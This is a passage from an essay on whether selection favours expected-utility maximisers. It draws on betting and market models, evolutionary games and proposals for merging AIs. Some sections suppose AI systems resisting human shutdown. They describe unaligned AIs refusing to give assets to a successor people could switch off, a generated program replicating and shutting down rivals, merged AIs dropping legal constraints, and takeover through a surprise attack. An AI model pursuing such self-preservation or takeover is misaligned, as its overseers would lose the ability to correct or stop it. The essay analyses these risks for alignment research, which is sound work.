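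If the user runs the program, some of the code it generates might improve the program. Copies could multiply until one group became better organised and shut down the rest. The result would resemble an agent ruthlessly pursuing paperclips, although nobody trained the predictor to pursue them. Veedrac concludes that being very good at general tasks makes dangerous plans available, and that an agent only carries them out. The story requires search during training and while the program runs, but it doesn't require the predictor to search when it answers.

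*Tools want to become agents* gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion. It argues that a tool asked for the best plan for a task may propose that its owner use it as an agent, because the best plan makes good use of everything the owner has, and the tool is one of the most useful of those things.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation in which Wentworth argues that the problem comes from the difficulty of searching for a plan that works. Wentworth expects most plans that would cure cancer to involve gathering resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and most plans take no account of them. On this view, the problem is the same whether an agent chooses the plan or a predictor prints it.

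A commenter tested this argument by replacing "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". The argument has the same form, but chess programs win without gathering resources, so whether it holds must depend on the task. The commenter asked why curing cancer should count as dangerous when chess does not. Others suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. The commenter agreed that more agent-like systems would do such tasks better but doubted that a system had to be agent-like to do them very well.

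One reader of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also called Veedrac's separation of optimisation from agency clearly false on any reasonable definitions of the two. *Agents are dangerous* explains that a system's structure might matter because an agent with general-purpose search can optimise anything its model of the world covers and can give itself more optimisation power. The text predictor can do neither until somebody runs the program it writes.

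Veedrac's story supports the idea that a system can have powerful effects because of past optimisation. But it gives no reason to think such a system will last. The predictor does nothing to defend itself, and the agent that arises from its answer could replace it.

### How much optimisation power lasting requires

The most demanding version of the argument concerns a system that has to protect the whole world. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that there is no visible way for everyone to retreat to safe, weak problems. He also claims that nobody has found a "pivotal weak act", something an AI too weak to be dangerous could do to stop every other AI from destroying the world. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts this claim but argues that spreading the work across many institutions would be safer than having one laboratory attempt it with a single powerful system. The power would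 still have to exist, but no single system would need to hold all of it.

Even granting these replies, a system that must hold on to its resources itself, while capable rivals keep trying to take them, must be able to steer at least towards its own survival. This is nearly true by Flint's definition, so we can't use it to predict whether rivals will attack or how many resources defence will take. It also doesn't follow that the system must maximise something. The pump machine could use a table that somebody else optimised, or stop at a level of safety that makes attacks not worthwhile. It could also have almost no optimisation power of its own, as long as someone who does have it finds the machine worth protecting.

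## Models of maximisers and non-maximisers in competition

Whether an unprotected non-maximiser lasts depends on how well it competes with its rivals. Economists began to argue about this in the 1950s because they wanted to know if they could safely assume that firms maximise profit.

In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that profitable firms survive in a market, however they reach their decisions. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a firm whose behaviour happened to maximise its returns would grow, and that any other firm would shrink unless it kept receiving outside resources. He concluded that economists could treat the surviving firms as maximisers, even if none of them had tried to maximise returns.

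In Alchian's version, a firm can survive without maximising profit if it does better than its rivals, just as a slow runner can win a race if everyone else is slower. A market also can't select profit maximisers if there aren't any. Stephen Enke replied in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that maximise profit, or come close, will earn enough to stay in business.

### A bet repeated many times

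Suppose an agent starts with $100 and can bet any share of its money, round after round, at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. If it stakes a share f each time, the logarithm of its wealth grows on average by

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

per round. This is highest at f = 0.2.

| Share staked | Average log growth per round | Expected money after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $122 |
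| 20% | 2.0% | $148 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $216 |
| 100% | Ruin at the first loss | $619 |

An agent that maximises expected money bets everything it has, because each dollar it bets returns $1.20 on average. Its expected $619 reflects a 0.6% chance of having $102,400 and a 99.4% chance of having nothing. If it keeps playing, it is certain to lose everything eventually.

This agent is coherent, and so are an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, which stakes 20% of its money each round, and one that maximises the expected value of −1 divided by its wealth, which stakes about 10%. A machine hard-wired to stake 20% every round does exactly as well as the logarithmic maximiser, and after 1,000 rounds it will typically have over 100 times as much as the maximiser that stakes about 10%. Selection here favours agents that bet as a logarithmic maximiser would, whether or not they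 maximise anything.

Gamblers know the 20% stake as the Kelly rule. Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that a similar result holds in asset markets, where the odds are prices that depend on what the traders do. If one trader's rule gives the fastest expected growth in their share of total wealth, that trader ends up with all the wealth. Some rational traders use rules that give slower growth, and traders whose rules can't be justified as rational choices can drive them out.

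Maximising can also cause a firm to fail. In a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, because its owners would rather have the rest now. Suppose the reserve covers four bad years in a row, and one year in ten is bad. The chance that any given five years will all be bad is only 1 in 100,000, but such a run will eventually happen, and the firm will fail. A firm that kept more of its earnings would be more likely to survive but worth less to its owners.

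### Markets where people can bet on anything

A market is complete if traders can buy a claim on every possible future, such as a ticket that pays $1 if each of the next three years is wet. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that survival in such a market depends only on traders' patience and beliefs, not on their attitude to risk.

Suppose half of all years are wet. Ann believes this, while Ben thinks 60% are. They are otherwise alike, and both have logarithmic utility. A wet year multiplies Ben's wealth relative to Ann's by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and a dry year multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Together, one wet year and one dry year multiply it by 0.96, so if they start with equal wealth, Ben will typically have about 13% as much as Ann after a century.

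Ann's attitude to risk would not change who wins in the end. Ben is sure that 60% of years will be wet in the long run, so he will sell his claims on any future in which half the years are wet for next to nothing. Ann buys them, and one of those futures happens. Attitude to risk mattered in the repeated bet because the odds were fixed and the agents could not choose how much to save. In this market, prices adjust and traders choose their savings.

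Patience can outweigh accuracy, though. If Ann values next year's consumption at 96% of this year's and Ben values it at 99%, Ann spends more of her wealth each year. Ben's wealth relative to Ann's then grows by about 2% every two years despite his mistake, and Ann's share of wealth eventually shrinks towards zero. Her spending is not irrational, because she prefers to consume early. Blume and Easley showed in later work that their conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

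The 2006 theorem applies only to expected-utility maximisers, such as Ann and Ben, so it can't show whether maximisers drive out other kinds of trader. The related results on learning are more relevant to capability, because they compare different ways of forming beliefs. In complete markets, traders who learn the true odds outlast equally patient traders who don't.

Even this advantage can disappear when markets are incomplete. If some traders are too optimistic about an asset, they may push its price so high that well-informed traders prefer to spend now rather than save. That is the right choice by their own preferences, but they save so little that the optimists end up with the wealth.

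Models of firms give similarly mixed results. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) first models firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Under reasonable conditions, only profit maximisers survived. But prices changed as firms grew, which changed which technologies were profitable, and the market could cycle forever. When investors could also fund firms, some firms that did not maximise profit stayed in business because investors with mistaken expectations kept putting money into them. Those investors could even grow richer. Friedman had allowed for firms that survive on outside money, but he gave no reason why that money would run out.

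### When rivals can see what you want

Traders in these markets respond to prices. In smaller contests, agents can also respond to what they know about their opponents, so being known to maximise its own payoff can put an agent at a disadvantage.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. If payoffs are measured in offspring, types of driver with higher payoffs become more common.

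| A driver's choice | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2 | 1 |
| Go straight | 3 | 0 |

When two payoff maximisers meet, each goes straight half the time, and both average 1.5. Now add hotheads, who want to go straight whatever happens. If a payoff maximiser can see that the other driver is a hothead, it swerves and gets 1, while the hothead gets 3. Two hotheads crash and get nothing. If h is the share of hotheads in the population, then

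hotheads average 3(1 − h), and payoff maximisers average 1.5(1 − h) + h.

The two are equal at h = 0.6. Hotheads spread below that share and decline above it, so the population settles at 60% hotheads and 40% payoff maximisers. Everyone then averages 1.2, which is less than they would get without hotheads.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, proved more generally that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some amount of distortion helps the player because of how opponents respond to it. If types with higher payoffs spread, the population will not converge on players who maximise their actual payoffs.

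A hothead could be a maximiser with a strange goal or a car with its steering locked, because a rival who can see either one will swerve. The result counts against selection for one particular goal, and it allows for systems that don't maximise at all. It does not show that a car with locked steering would do well in a contest that required more than one kind of move.

If drivers can't see each other's types, hotheads lose their advantage. As long as hotheads make up less than half the population, payoff maximisers can swerve more often, so that half of all drivers still go straight. Every driver then averages 1.5. If hotheads make up more than half, they do worse than payoff maximisers and their share falls. A stable population can therefore contain any share of hotheads from zero to 50%, but an observer who saw only how often drivers swerved couldn't tell it from a population of payoff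 maximisers.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied both cases in 2007, allowing every possible utility function. If players cannot see each other's preferences, stable behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium of the real payoffs, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. If they can, stable behaviour must be efficient. In the population playing chicken, a new type could behave like a payoff maximiser towards everyone else but swerve whenever it met its own kind. It would get 2 in those meetings instead of 1.5 and would spread. Biologists and economists call this a secret handshake.

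Partial visibility is harder to analyse. Dekel and his co-authors found that even a rare signal can upset an otherwise stable equilibrium if it fully reveals the opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if each signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any player who alone changed their choice would do worse) is stable, however often players receive signals. Stability therefore depends on how much a rival can learn from one signal, and nobody knows how much future AI systems will be able to learn about each other's goals.

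### One game or many

A fixed habit takes little computation to follow, but it may need replacing whenever the situation changes. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton modelled this trade-off in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*.

In their game, two players each choose a number. A player who chooses a when the other chooses b gets

a(κb + m − a),

where m is fixed and κ measures how much each player's choice helps or harms the other. Take two neighbouring shops that decide how much to spend on advertising their street, with m = 12 and κ = 1/2. If each cares only about its own profit, both choose 8 and get 64. If each gives the other's profit a third of the weight of its own, both choose 9 and get 67.5.

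If each shop can see what the other wants, a selfish shop does worse next to a generous one than a second generous shop would. The generous shop cuts its spending to about 8.7, leaving the selfish one with about 66.9, whereas two generous shops get 67.5 each. Spite can also be stable. If κ = −1, so that each shop's advertising draws customers from the other, the stable weight on the neighbour's profit is minus one third. Each shop then gets 13.5, less than the 16 each would get if both were selfish.

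DiGiovanni and colleagues then added players who always choose the same number, and the generous maximisers were no longer the only stable type. If thinking also lowers a player's payoff, and the players face a single game, the only stable strategy is to play the selfish equilibrium every time, which in the advertising game means always choosing 8. A shop that does this without calculating does better than one that calculates and reaches the same answer, because it avoids the loss from thinking.

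This reverses when players face many games. A habit-follower must store a separate number for each game, whereas a maximiser can store one weight and use it to work out what to do in any game. In numerical experiments, when the penalty for storing extra numbers was large enough, the population converged on maximisers who gave some weight to the other player's payoff.

This is the best support in these models for the idea that competition favours maximising itself. It depends on the variety of situations and on the burden of storing habits. A machine that does one job in a stable setting, like the pump machine with its fixed table, gains little from a general ability to maximise, whereas a system that must deal with everything would need an enormous table. However, the model includes only two ways of choosing. It leaves out satisficers and quantilizers, which could also apply one general method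 to many games.

### Worse strategies that last

A type can also survive without matching the best one, if selection against it is weak or conditions change. Liang and Brinkman (2022), in *Evolution of innate behavioral strategies through competitive population dynamics*, simulated simple organisms that search for food. They placed 500 of them on a 128 × 128 grid of sites, each with one of five resource levels. Each organism inherited five numbers, which set how quickly it would leave a site of each level, and it did no planning. Organisms reproduced faster on richer sites, and each site had room for only one. At regular intervals, a catastrophe killed organisms at random until 500 were left.

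After 20,000 catastrophes, the survivors left the three poorest kinds of site at close to the maximum rate of 10, and the richest at only about 0.5. They left the second-richest sites at an average rate of about 8, but organisms with very different rates persisted because this rate made little difference to their success.

At low densities, Liang and Brinkman could derive a function that predicted which organisms would do best, as if evolution were maximising it. At higher densities they couldn't, because an organism's success depended too much on the others. Over a range of densities, many types coexisted for very long periods, and at very high densities the ranking of types reversed. So there may be no best strategy independent of who else is competing. But none of these organisms searched for a maximum, so the simulation can't show how they would have done against one that did.

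Heitzig's research agenda includes studying that kind of contest directly, by mapping the attractors of mixed populations of optimising and non-optimising agents. An attractor is a state to which a population returns from a range of starting points, as the chicken population returns to 60% hotheads. A map of attractors would show which starting mixtures let non-optimisers survive, and how large a shock would tip the population into a state where they don't. He does not appear to have published such a map, and his later work with Potham concerns how a single robot should treat people.

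### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a different way to keep up with a dangerous maximiser: copying its strategies. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence. By influence he means flexible resources that people could later use for whatever they decided they wanted.

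If people control 99% of resources and an AI controls 1%, people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group does as well as the AI, people should keep about 99% of the influence. This is called a strategy-stealing argument, after a proof about board games in which an extra move can never hurt. The second player in such a game can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy, and both players can't win.

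For non-maximisers this is a hopeful model, because a group could copy a maximiser's methods of gathering resources without adopting its goal. The group would need comparable power to steer events, but it could stop maximising once its share was safe. Christiano and his readers identified several ways in which the assumption could fail:

- People may care less about the distant future than the AI does, and spend resources that it would have invested. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage.
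- People may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Christiano was particularly concerned about this.
- The AI's best strategy may be too complicated for people to understand, so they can't copy it without relying on AI systems of their own.
- Some strategies work only for whoever moves first. If a surprise attack kills everyone, its victims can't copy it.

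The cryptographer Wei Dai argued that an AI assistant that respects its user's mistakes will compete badly against an AI that has no such user. If it overrules those mistakes, the user has less control over it. Christiano answered that the user would ask the assistant to gain resources and keep them under the user's control, and would leave the methods to the assistant rather than give narrow instructions such as "start a car company". Wei Dai objected that Christiano had elsewhere described much narrower requests when arguing that such assistants would be safe.

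The assumption can also fail when both sides have identical options. Unlike in a board game, both sides in a real conflict may lose. Suppose A and B take turns choosing whether to press a button that gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of winning and otherwise destroys them both. If neither presses it, each has a 50% chance of winning. Either can also surrender. Both value their own victory at 3 and destruction at 0, but A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's at 0.

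If A passes, B will press, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 it expects from an even chance. A would then expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Pressing first would give A 1.8, but surrendering gives it 2, so A surrenders. A loses despite having the same button as B and moving first, because it cares more about avoiding destruction.

### Theft, rewriting and fast growth

Traders in the market models lose wealth through bad bets, low savings or high spending, but never through theft. Even a small amount of theft could change who survives. In the repeated bet, if a thief takes 1% of the wealth of the agent that stakes 20% each round, and does so every round, that agent's growth falls from 2.0% to about 1.0%, below the 1.5% of the agent that stakes 10%. The better bettor then falls behind unless it can defend itself, so a model without theft omits much of what the claim about optimisation power covers.

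The models also keep each agent's type fixed, so no agent can change another's goal. New types appear by mutation or when someone adds them, and old types disappear because they have fewer offspring or less money. In the chicken population, a driver who could reprogram every opponent to swerve would average 3, while everyone else averaged at most 1.2. Selection would then favour skill at reprogramming others and protection against it, neither of which is part of the original game.

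The theorem about complete markets assumes that total consumption stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, warn that selection for accurate beliefs can fail when consumption grows too quickly. Selection can also be too slow to matter. Ben still had 13% of Ann's wealth after a century of betting on the wrong odds. If an agent began with a thousandth of the world's wealth and doubled it every year, while everyone else's wealth stayed the same, it would own more than all the others combined after ten years. The first agent to start growing this fast could therefore win, even with a strategy that would lose in the long run.

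## Would two optimisers merge, and what would the result be?

Two agents of similar strength have reason to bargain, because a fight could leave each with less than a deal would, but an agent that outgrows all its rivals has little reason to. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared the choice between two such equals to that of two companies deciding whether to trade or merge. Companies that trade pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs, but the merged company's managers have interests of their own, and the owners must pay to keep them working in the owners' interest.

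Two AIs might avoid this last cost by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and assets to it. They would have to check only once, while building the new AI, that it had no interests except the agreed ones. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

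Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves could adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Dai noted that this process might stop once only two groups were left, since there would be no third party for both to trust.

The proposal assumes that AIs have utility functions to average. In a later discussion, one participant argued that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise, probably far more easily than humans could do anything similar. The participant expected AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, to have an advantage in doing this.

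### What merging would mean for everyone else

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people. In 2019 Dai replied, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves. Preserving today's legal institutions in order to protect people would then probably be futile. A system like the pump machine, which survives because the police protect it, would last only if the merged agent had some other reason to value it.

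Dai also thought that agents unable to merge would be less competitive. A corrigible AI, for example, lets people shut down or change both it and any successor it builds. An AI without this restriction would have little reason to give its assets to a joint successor that those people could switch off, so the corrigible AI would miss whatever merging saves. People could give up the off switch in return for some weight in the successor's utility function, as the programmers of the paperclip machine did, but they could not then correct a mistake in how that function represented their wishes.

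How large this disadvantage is depends on how much cheaper merging is than trading, and Dai gave no estimate.

### Why a joint successor would add up utilities

Dai's weighted average comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each could use a factory. Compare two ways of tossing a coin:

- Heads, both AIs get a factory; tails, neither does.
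- Heads, only the paperclip AI gets one; tails, only the staple AI does.

Each AI has an even chance of a factory either way. If it cares only about its own product, it doesn't mind which toss they use. Harsanyi required that if two prospects are equally good for every member, they are equally good for the group. The merged agent must therefore be indifferent too. If it maximises the expected value of some function V, then

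½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(paperclip factory) + ½V(staple factory).

Setting V(neither) to zero gives V(both) = V(paperclip factory) + V(staple factory). In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use this step, with fruit instead of factories, to derive the general result that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so the two AIs would have to bargain over them.

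Harsanyi assumed that the group satisfies the axioms of expected-utility theory, so his theorem can't show that two AIs would choose to build a successor that satisfies them. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived a weighted sum without this assumption. He assumed only that the successor can choose between policies at random before it starts work, and that the parties want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning one that can't be made better for either party without making it worse for the other.

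Suppose the successor has four possible policies, with these utilities for its founders:

| Policy | Paperclip AI | Staple AI |
|---|---|---|
| All paperclips | 10 | 0 |
| Even split | 8 | 8 |
| Mostly staples | 4 | 8.5 |
| All staples | 0 | 10 |

The successor can improve on "mostly staples" by tossing a coin between the even split and all staples, even though no other single policy in the table is better for both AIs. The paperclip AI still expects 4, and the staple AI's expectation rises to 9. Allowing random mixtures like this makes the set of possible deals convex, so any deal that can't be improved for one AI without hurting the other maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The even split is best with equal weights, and all paperclips is best with a weight of 0.9 on paperclips, but "mostly staples" isn't best with any weights.

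When the founders have the same beliefs, a deal that can't be improved for one founder without making another worse off amounts to maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. The same reasoning led John and David to sign a contract about pizza, and it supports both the first and third claims.

### Paperclips or staples

Two months after proposing mergers, Dai found cases where the founders wouldn't accept this kind of successor. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another has the same goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both would fail if, for example, they fought a ruinous war or each converted half of the universe.

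Suppose a joint successor would have a 51% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it pursued that, and a 49% chance of reaching the staple goal if it pursued that instead. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities, it will always make paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it will refuse to merge.

Changing the weights doesn't help. If paperclips have weight w, the successor compares 0.51w with 0.49(1 − w). It makes only paperclips if w is above 0.49 and only staples if w is below 0.49. At 0.49 the two goals tie, and tossing a coin between them is as good as pursuing either. A fair lottery therefore does maximise a weighted sum, as Critch's result requires, but only at that weight. Even then, the successor has no reason to toss the coin rather than make only paperclips, because an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes.

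A reader later proposed a repair in which the two AIs hand over their power, toss a coin that both trust, and only then build a successor that maximises the winner's utility function. The successor is an ordinary maximiser because the coin is tossed before it is built.

The coin toss can be weighted. Suppose that in a war the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning and the staple AI 30%, with a 10% chance that both are ruined. If the winner of the toss is sure to reach its goal, a toss weighted 65 to 35 gives each AI a better chance than fighting. The AI that loses the toss will want to back out, so the arrangement works only if it no longer can.

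Dai's example also depends on all-or-nothing goals. Suppose instead that each AI's utility is the square root of its share of the universe. A successor that weights the two equally then gives each of them half, for a utility of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 each, whereas an even coin toss for the whole universe gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Raising the paperclip AI's weight to 0.6 increases its share smoothly to about 69%, so the founders can get almost any division by choosing the weights. One critic of Ngo's later work on coalitions expected realistic agents to have preferences more like these. If so, most mergers would not need a coin toss, and the successor would be an expected-utility maximiser from the start.

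### Two guesses at a safe

Dai's other example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each try costs $1. Both value the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure of its guess at the combination, but the guesses differ because the AIs have different priors (initial beliefs). Acting separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, which is more than 2, so both will try.

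Now suppose they merge into an AI that averages their priors. It gives each guess a probability of about 0.45 and expects

0.45 × 3 = 1.35

from trying either. Since that is less than 2, it tries neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so neither will agree to merge.

At most one of the guesses is right, so an outsider might think the merged AI is being sensible. The two founders might become less confident once they learned of each other's guesses. Critch assumes that they have already taken each other's guesses into account and still disagree, with each knowing what the other believes. He calls this assumption critical, because parties normally learn from each other's behaviour while they bargain.

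In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) worked out what a successor should do when such a disagreement persists. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot's sensors will show the cake as red and a 10% chance that they will show green, while Bob thinks the reverse.

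A robot that averaged their beliefs and added their utilities would always split the cake, since 20 + 20 is more than 30. But suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. By her own beliefs, Alice expects

(0.9 × 30) + (0.1 × 0) = 27,

and by his, so does Bob. Both prefer this bet to a certain 20.

Desai and colleagues proved that every Pareto optimal policy works in this way. The robot must use each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person. It must also update the weights as it learns more:

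new weight ∝ original weight × probability the person gave to what the robot has observed.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. If they had shared beliefs, they would have given every observation the same probability, so the weights would never have changed and Harsanyi's fixed-weight sum would have been right.

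The same rule solves the safe problem. The successor would treat each guess as worth 2.7 to the AI that made it, so it would try both. If one guess opened the safe, the weight of the AI that made it would grow at least ninefold relative to the other's, because the other AI had given that guess at most a 10% chance.

Desai and colleagues also ran a small test on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping. The agent set off towards goal 2. After eight moves without a slip, which had a probability of only 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 under the second principal's beliefs, it turned towards goal 1. When the lake was made slippery, the first move slipped. The first principal had thought this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero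 and stayed there.

A merger of this kind can look good to both principals at the start and still leave one with almost no influence, and that principal may then regret the deal. In the first run, the second principal's estimate of their own future reward fell sharply once the agent turned. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that losing parties may be tempted to stop cooperating.

It is debatable whether the successor is an expected-utility maximiser. The weights it gives its founders' interests change, so it does not combine one set of beliefs with one fixed weighting. But Critch shows that it follows the same policy as an ordinary maximiser would in an imaginary world where a hidden coin toss had decided, at the start, whose beliefs were true and whose utility counted. The changing weights correspond to that maximiser's changing beliefs about how the coin landed.

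That coin doesn't exist, and a red cake isn't evidence that Alice's interests matter more than Bob's. The imaginary maximiser is a mathematical construction, like Shah's function for the twitching creature. It is more useful than Shah's function, though, because anyone who knows the founders' beliefs and utilities can use it to predict what the successor will do next.

### A couple that cares about fairness

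Dai concluded from his examples that we shouldn't expect AIs to follow standard decision theory, since two AIs that follow it may agree to build one that doesn't. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, later went further and rejected von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. He argued that a group can reasonably violate it, and he thought the same could be true of a person with several kinds of preference.

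In his example, Alice and Bob are a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, while Bob prefers Boston and would like California much more. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, in which case they will move there. They also have to decide where to go if he doesn't. Suppose their utilities are:

| City | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 7 | 1 |
| Boston | 4 | 6 |
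| California | 4 | 20 |

Garrabrant's rule takes a geometric average of the members' expected utilities. For two equal members, this ranks options in the same order as multiplying the two figures. If California is not a possibility, Boston scores 4 × 6 = 24 and Atlanta scores 7 × 1 = 7, so they choose Boston. The chance of California reverses this:

| If Bob doesn't get the job | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
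|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4.6 | 16.2 | 74.5 |
| Boston | 4 | 17.2 | 68.8 |

Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants most, so they let Alice have her way in the other case. This violates the independence axiom, because the chance of California is the same in both options. A couple that added their utilities would choose Boston both times.

As in the Allais puzzle, someone could try to exploit the violation by waiting until Bob has failed to get the job, then offering to let the couple switch to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse and keep to their plan, regarding Atlanta as fair because the gamble had favoured Bob. *On The Independence Axiom*, a later essay, argues more generally that dropping independence does not make an agent exploitable. It also suggests that the agents with the least reason to change themselves may be those that violate the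 axiom.

Several readers thought Garrabrant had given up too much. One suggested including the job offer in the description of each outcome. "Atlanta after Bob had a chance at California" would then be a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", and the couple could have an ordinary utility function, as the traveller to Paris could if hers ranked whole histories. Another said Bob should compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which would leave both better off. Garrabrant replied that he had deliberately chosen a decision too big for efficient compensation. A third reader argued that such a rule is a way for two people to reach decisions, and that calling it the couple's "preferences" only causes confusion.

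Garrabrant's rule is closer to Harsanyi's than it looks. In this example, the couple's choice also maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with each person's weight equal to 1 divided by their expected utility. Without California, Alice's weight is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times Bob's. With it, her weight is 16.2 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 3.5 times his. The couple violate independence because their weights depend on what else might have happened. If they had made one plan at the start for every possibility and kept to it, one set of weights would cover all their choices. The difference between the two rules matters most when a merged agent faces possibilities that its founders never considered.

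### Coalitions instead of a single utility function

The founders of a merger will often fail to foresee everything. Richard Ngo made this problem central to coalitional agency, his 2025 proposal. He describes an agent as a set of subagents that cooperate and compete, each of which may contain smaller subagents. He asks how a group of expected-utility maximisers would organise itself, and finds the weighted sum too rigid.

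Suppose Alice and Bob each value every extra cake as much as the last. A successor that gives Alice's preferences more weight than Bob's will give her all the cakes. If it weights them equally, it is indifferent to who gets the cakes, and a tiny bribe could change how it divides them.

A commenter replied that true maximisers would be happy with equal weights, because the successor would give the cakes to whoever was cheaper to supply. Suppose the successor has $12, and a coin toss decides whose cakes cost $1 and whose cost $2. If it spends $6 on each person, each gets either six cakes or three, for an average of 4.5. If it spends everything on the person whose cakes are cheaper, each gets twelve cakes half the time, for an average of six.

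Ngo agreed, but thought the arrangement would break down under slightly less ideal conditions. Each party has a reason to misstate how hard it is to supply, and whoever learns that they will get no more cakes has a reason to break the deal. Alice's friends could also sell cheap pies to the coalition on condition that she eats them, which would direct Bob's resources to her.

He therefore expects parties to bargain over a procedure for making decisions, and to choose one that each does best by following honestly. For example, if one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the cutter has a reason to make the pieces equal, and neither has to report how much they like cake. Other procedures, such as voting or giving each party sole control over one kind of decision, can handle problems nobody foresaw while bargaining, which a detailed plan can't.

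For a more complex agent, Ngo suggests that the members combine their beliefs through prediction markets, choose between plans by auction, and settle values by vote. The market prices would serve as the coalition's beliefs and the vote results as its goals. He sees some support for this in Critch's shifting weights, because the founders are in effect betting their influence on their predictions. But he calls the theory vague and tentative, and he has not proved that bargaining among maximisers leads to such a system.

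Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) prove results about a much simpler kind of coalition in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each agent by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes, and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They ask whether every member can do better under the coalition's probabilities than under its own.

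Suppose two agents both assign a 90% probability to outcome A. One assigns 8% to B and 2% to C, and the other assigns 2% to B and 8% to C. The coalition could average the two probabilities for each outcome. Or it could use logarithmic pooling, which means multiplying the two probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| Probabilities used | A | B | C | Each agent's expected utility |
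|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own | 90% | 8% or 2% | 2% or 8% | −0.375 |
| Average of the two | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |

The logarithmic pool helps both agents because it puts more probability on the outcome they agree about, while averaging hurts both. Lee and colleagues proved that averaging can never help one member without hurting another, because it amounts to choosing a dictator at random. Logarithmic pooling can help everyone if there are at least three possible outcomes, but not if there are only two. For some groups of agents, no set of positive weights benefits every member.

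These results compare membership with an agent getting its own way entirely. But without a deal, the paperclip and staple AIs may destroy each other, so a random dictator can still leave both better off. The model also defines an agent's utility by that agent's predictions, so it fits systems trained to predict text better than an AI whose goals and beliefs are separate.

A critic of coalitional agency argued that a coalition would be unstable, because its members could choose a leader at random and become an ordinary maximiser. Ngo replied that a random choice would be far from Pareto optimal. For the AIs with square-root utilities, it gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while an even division gives each 0.71. But a successor that maximised an equally weighted sum would also give each of them 0.71. Ngo's case against the weighted sum therefore depends on founders who can lie, may want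 to leave and can't foresee what the successor will face.

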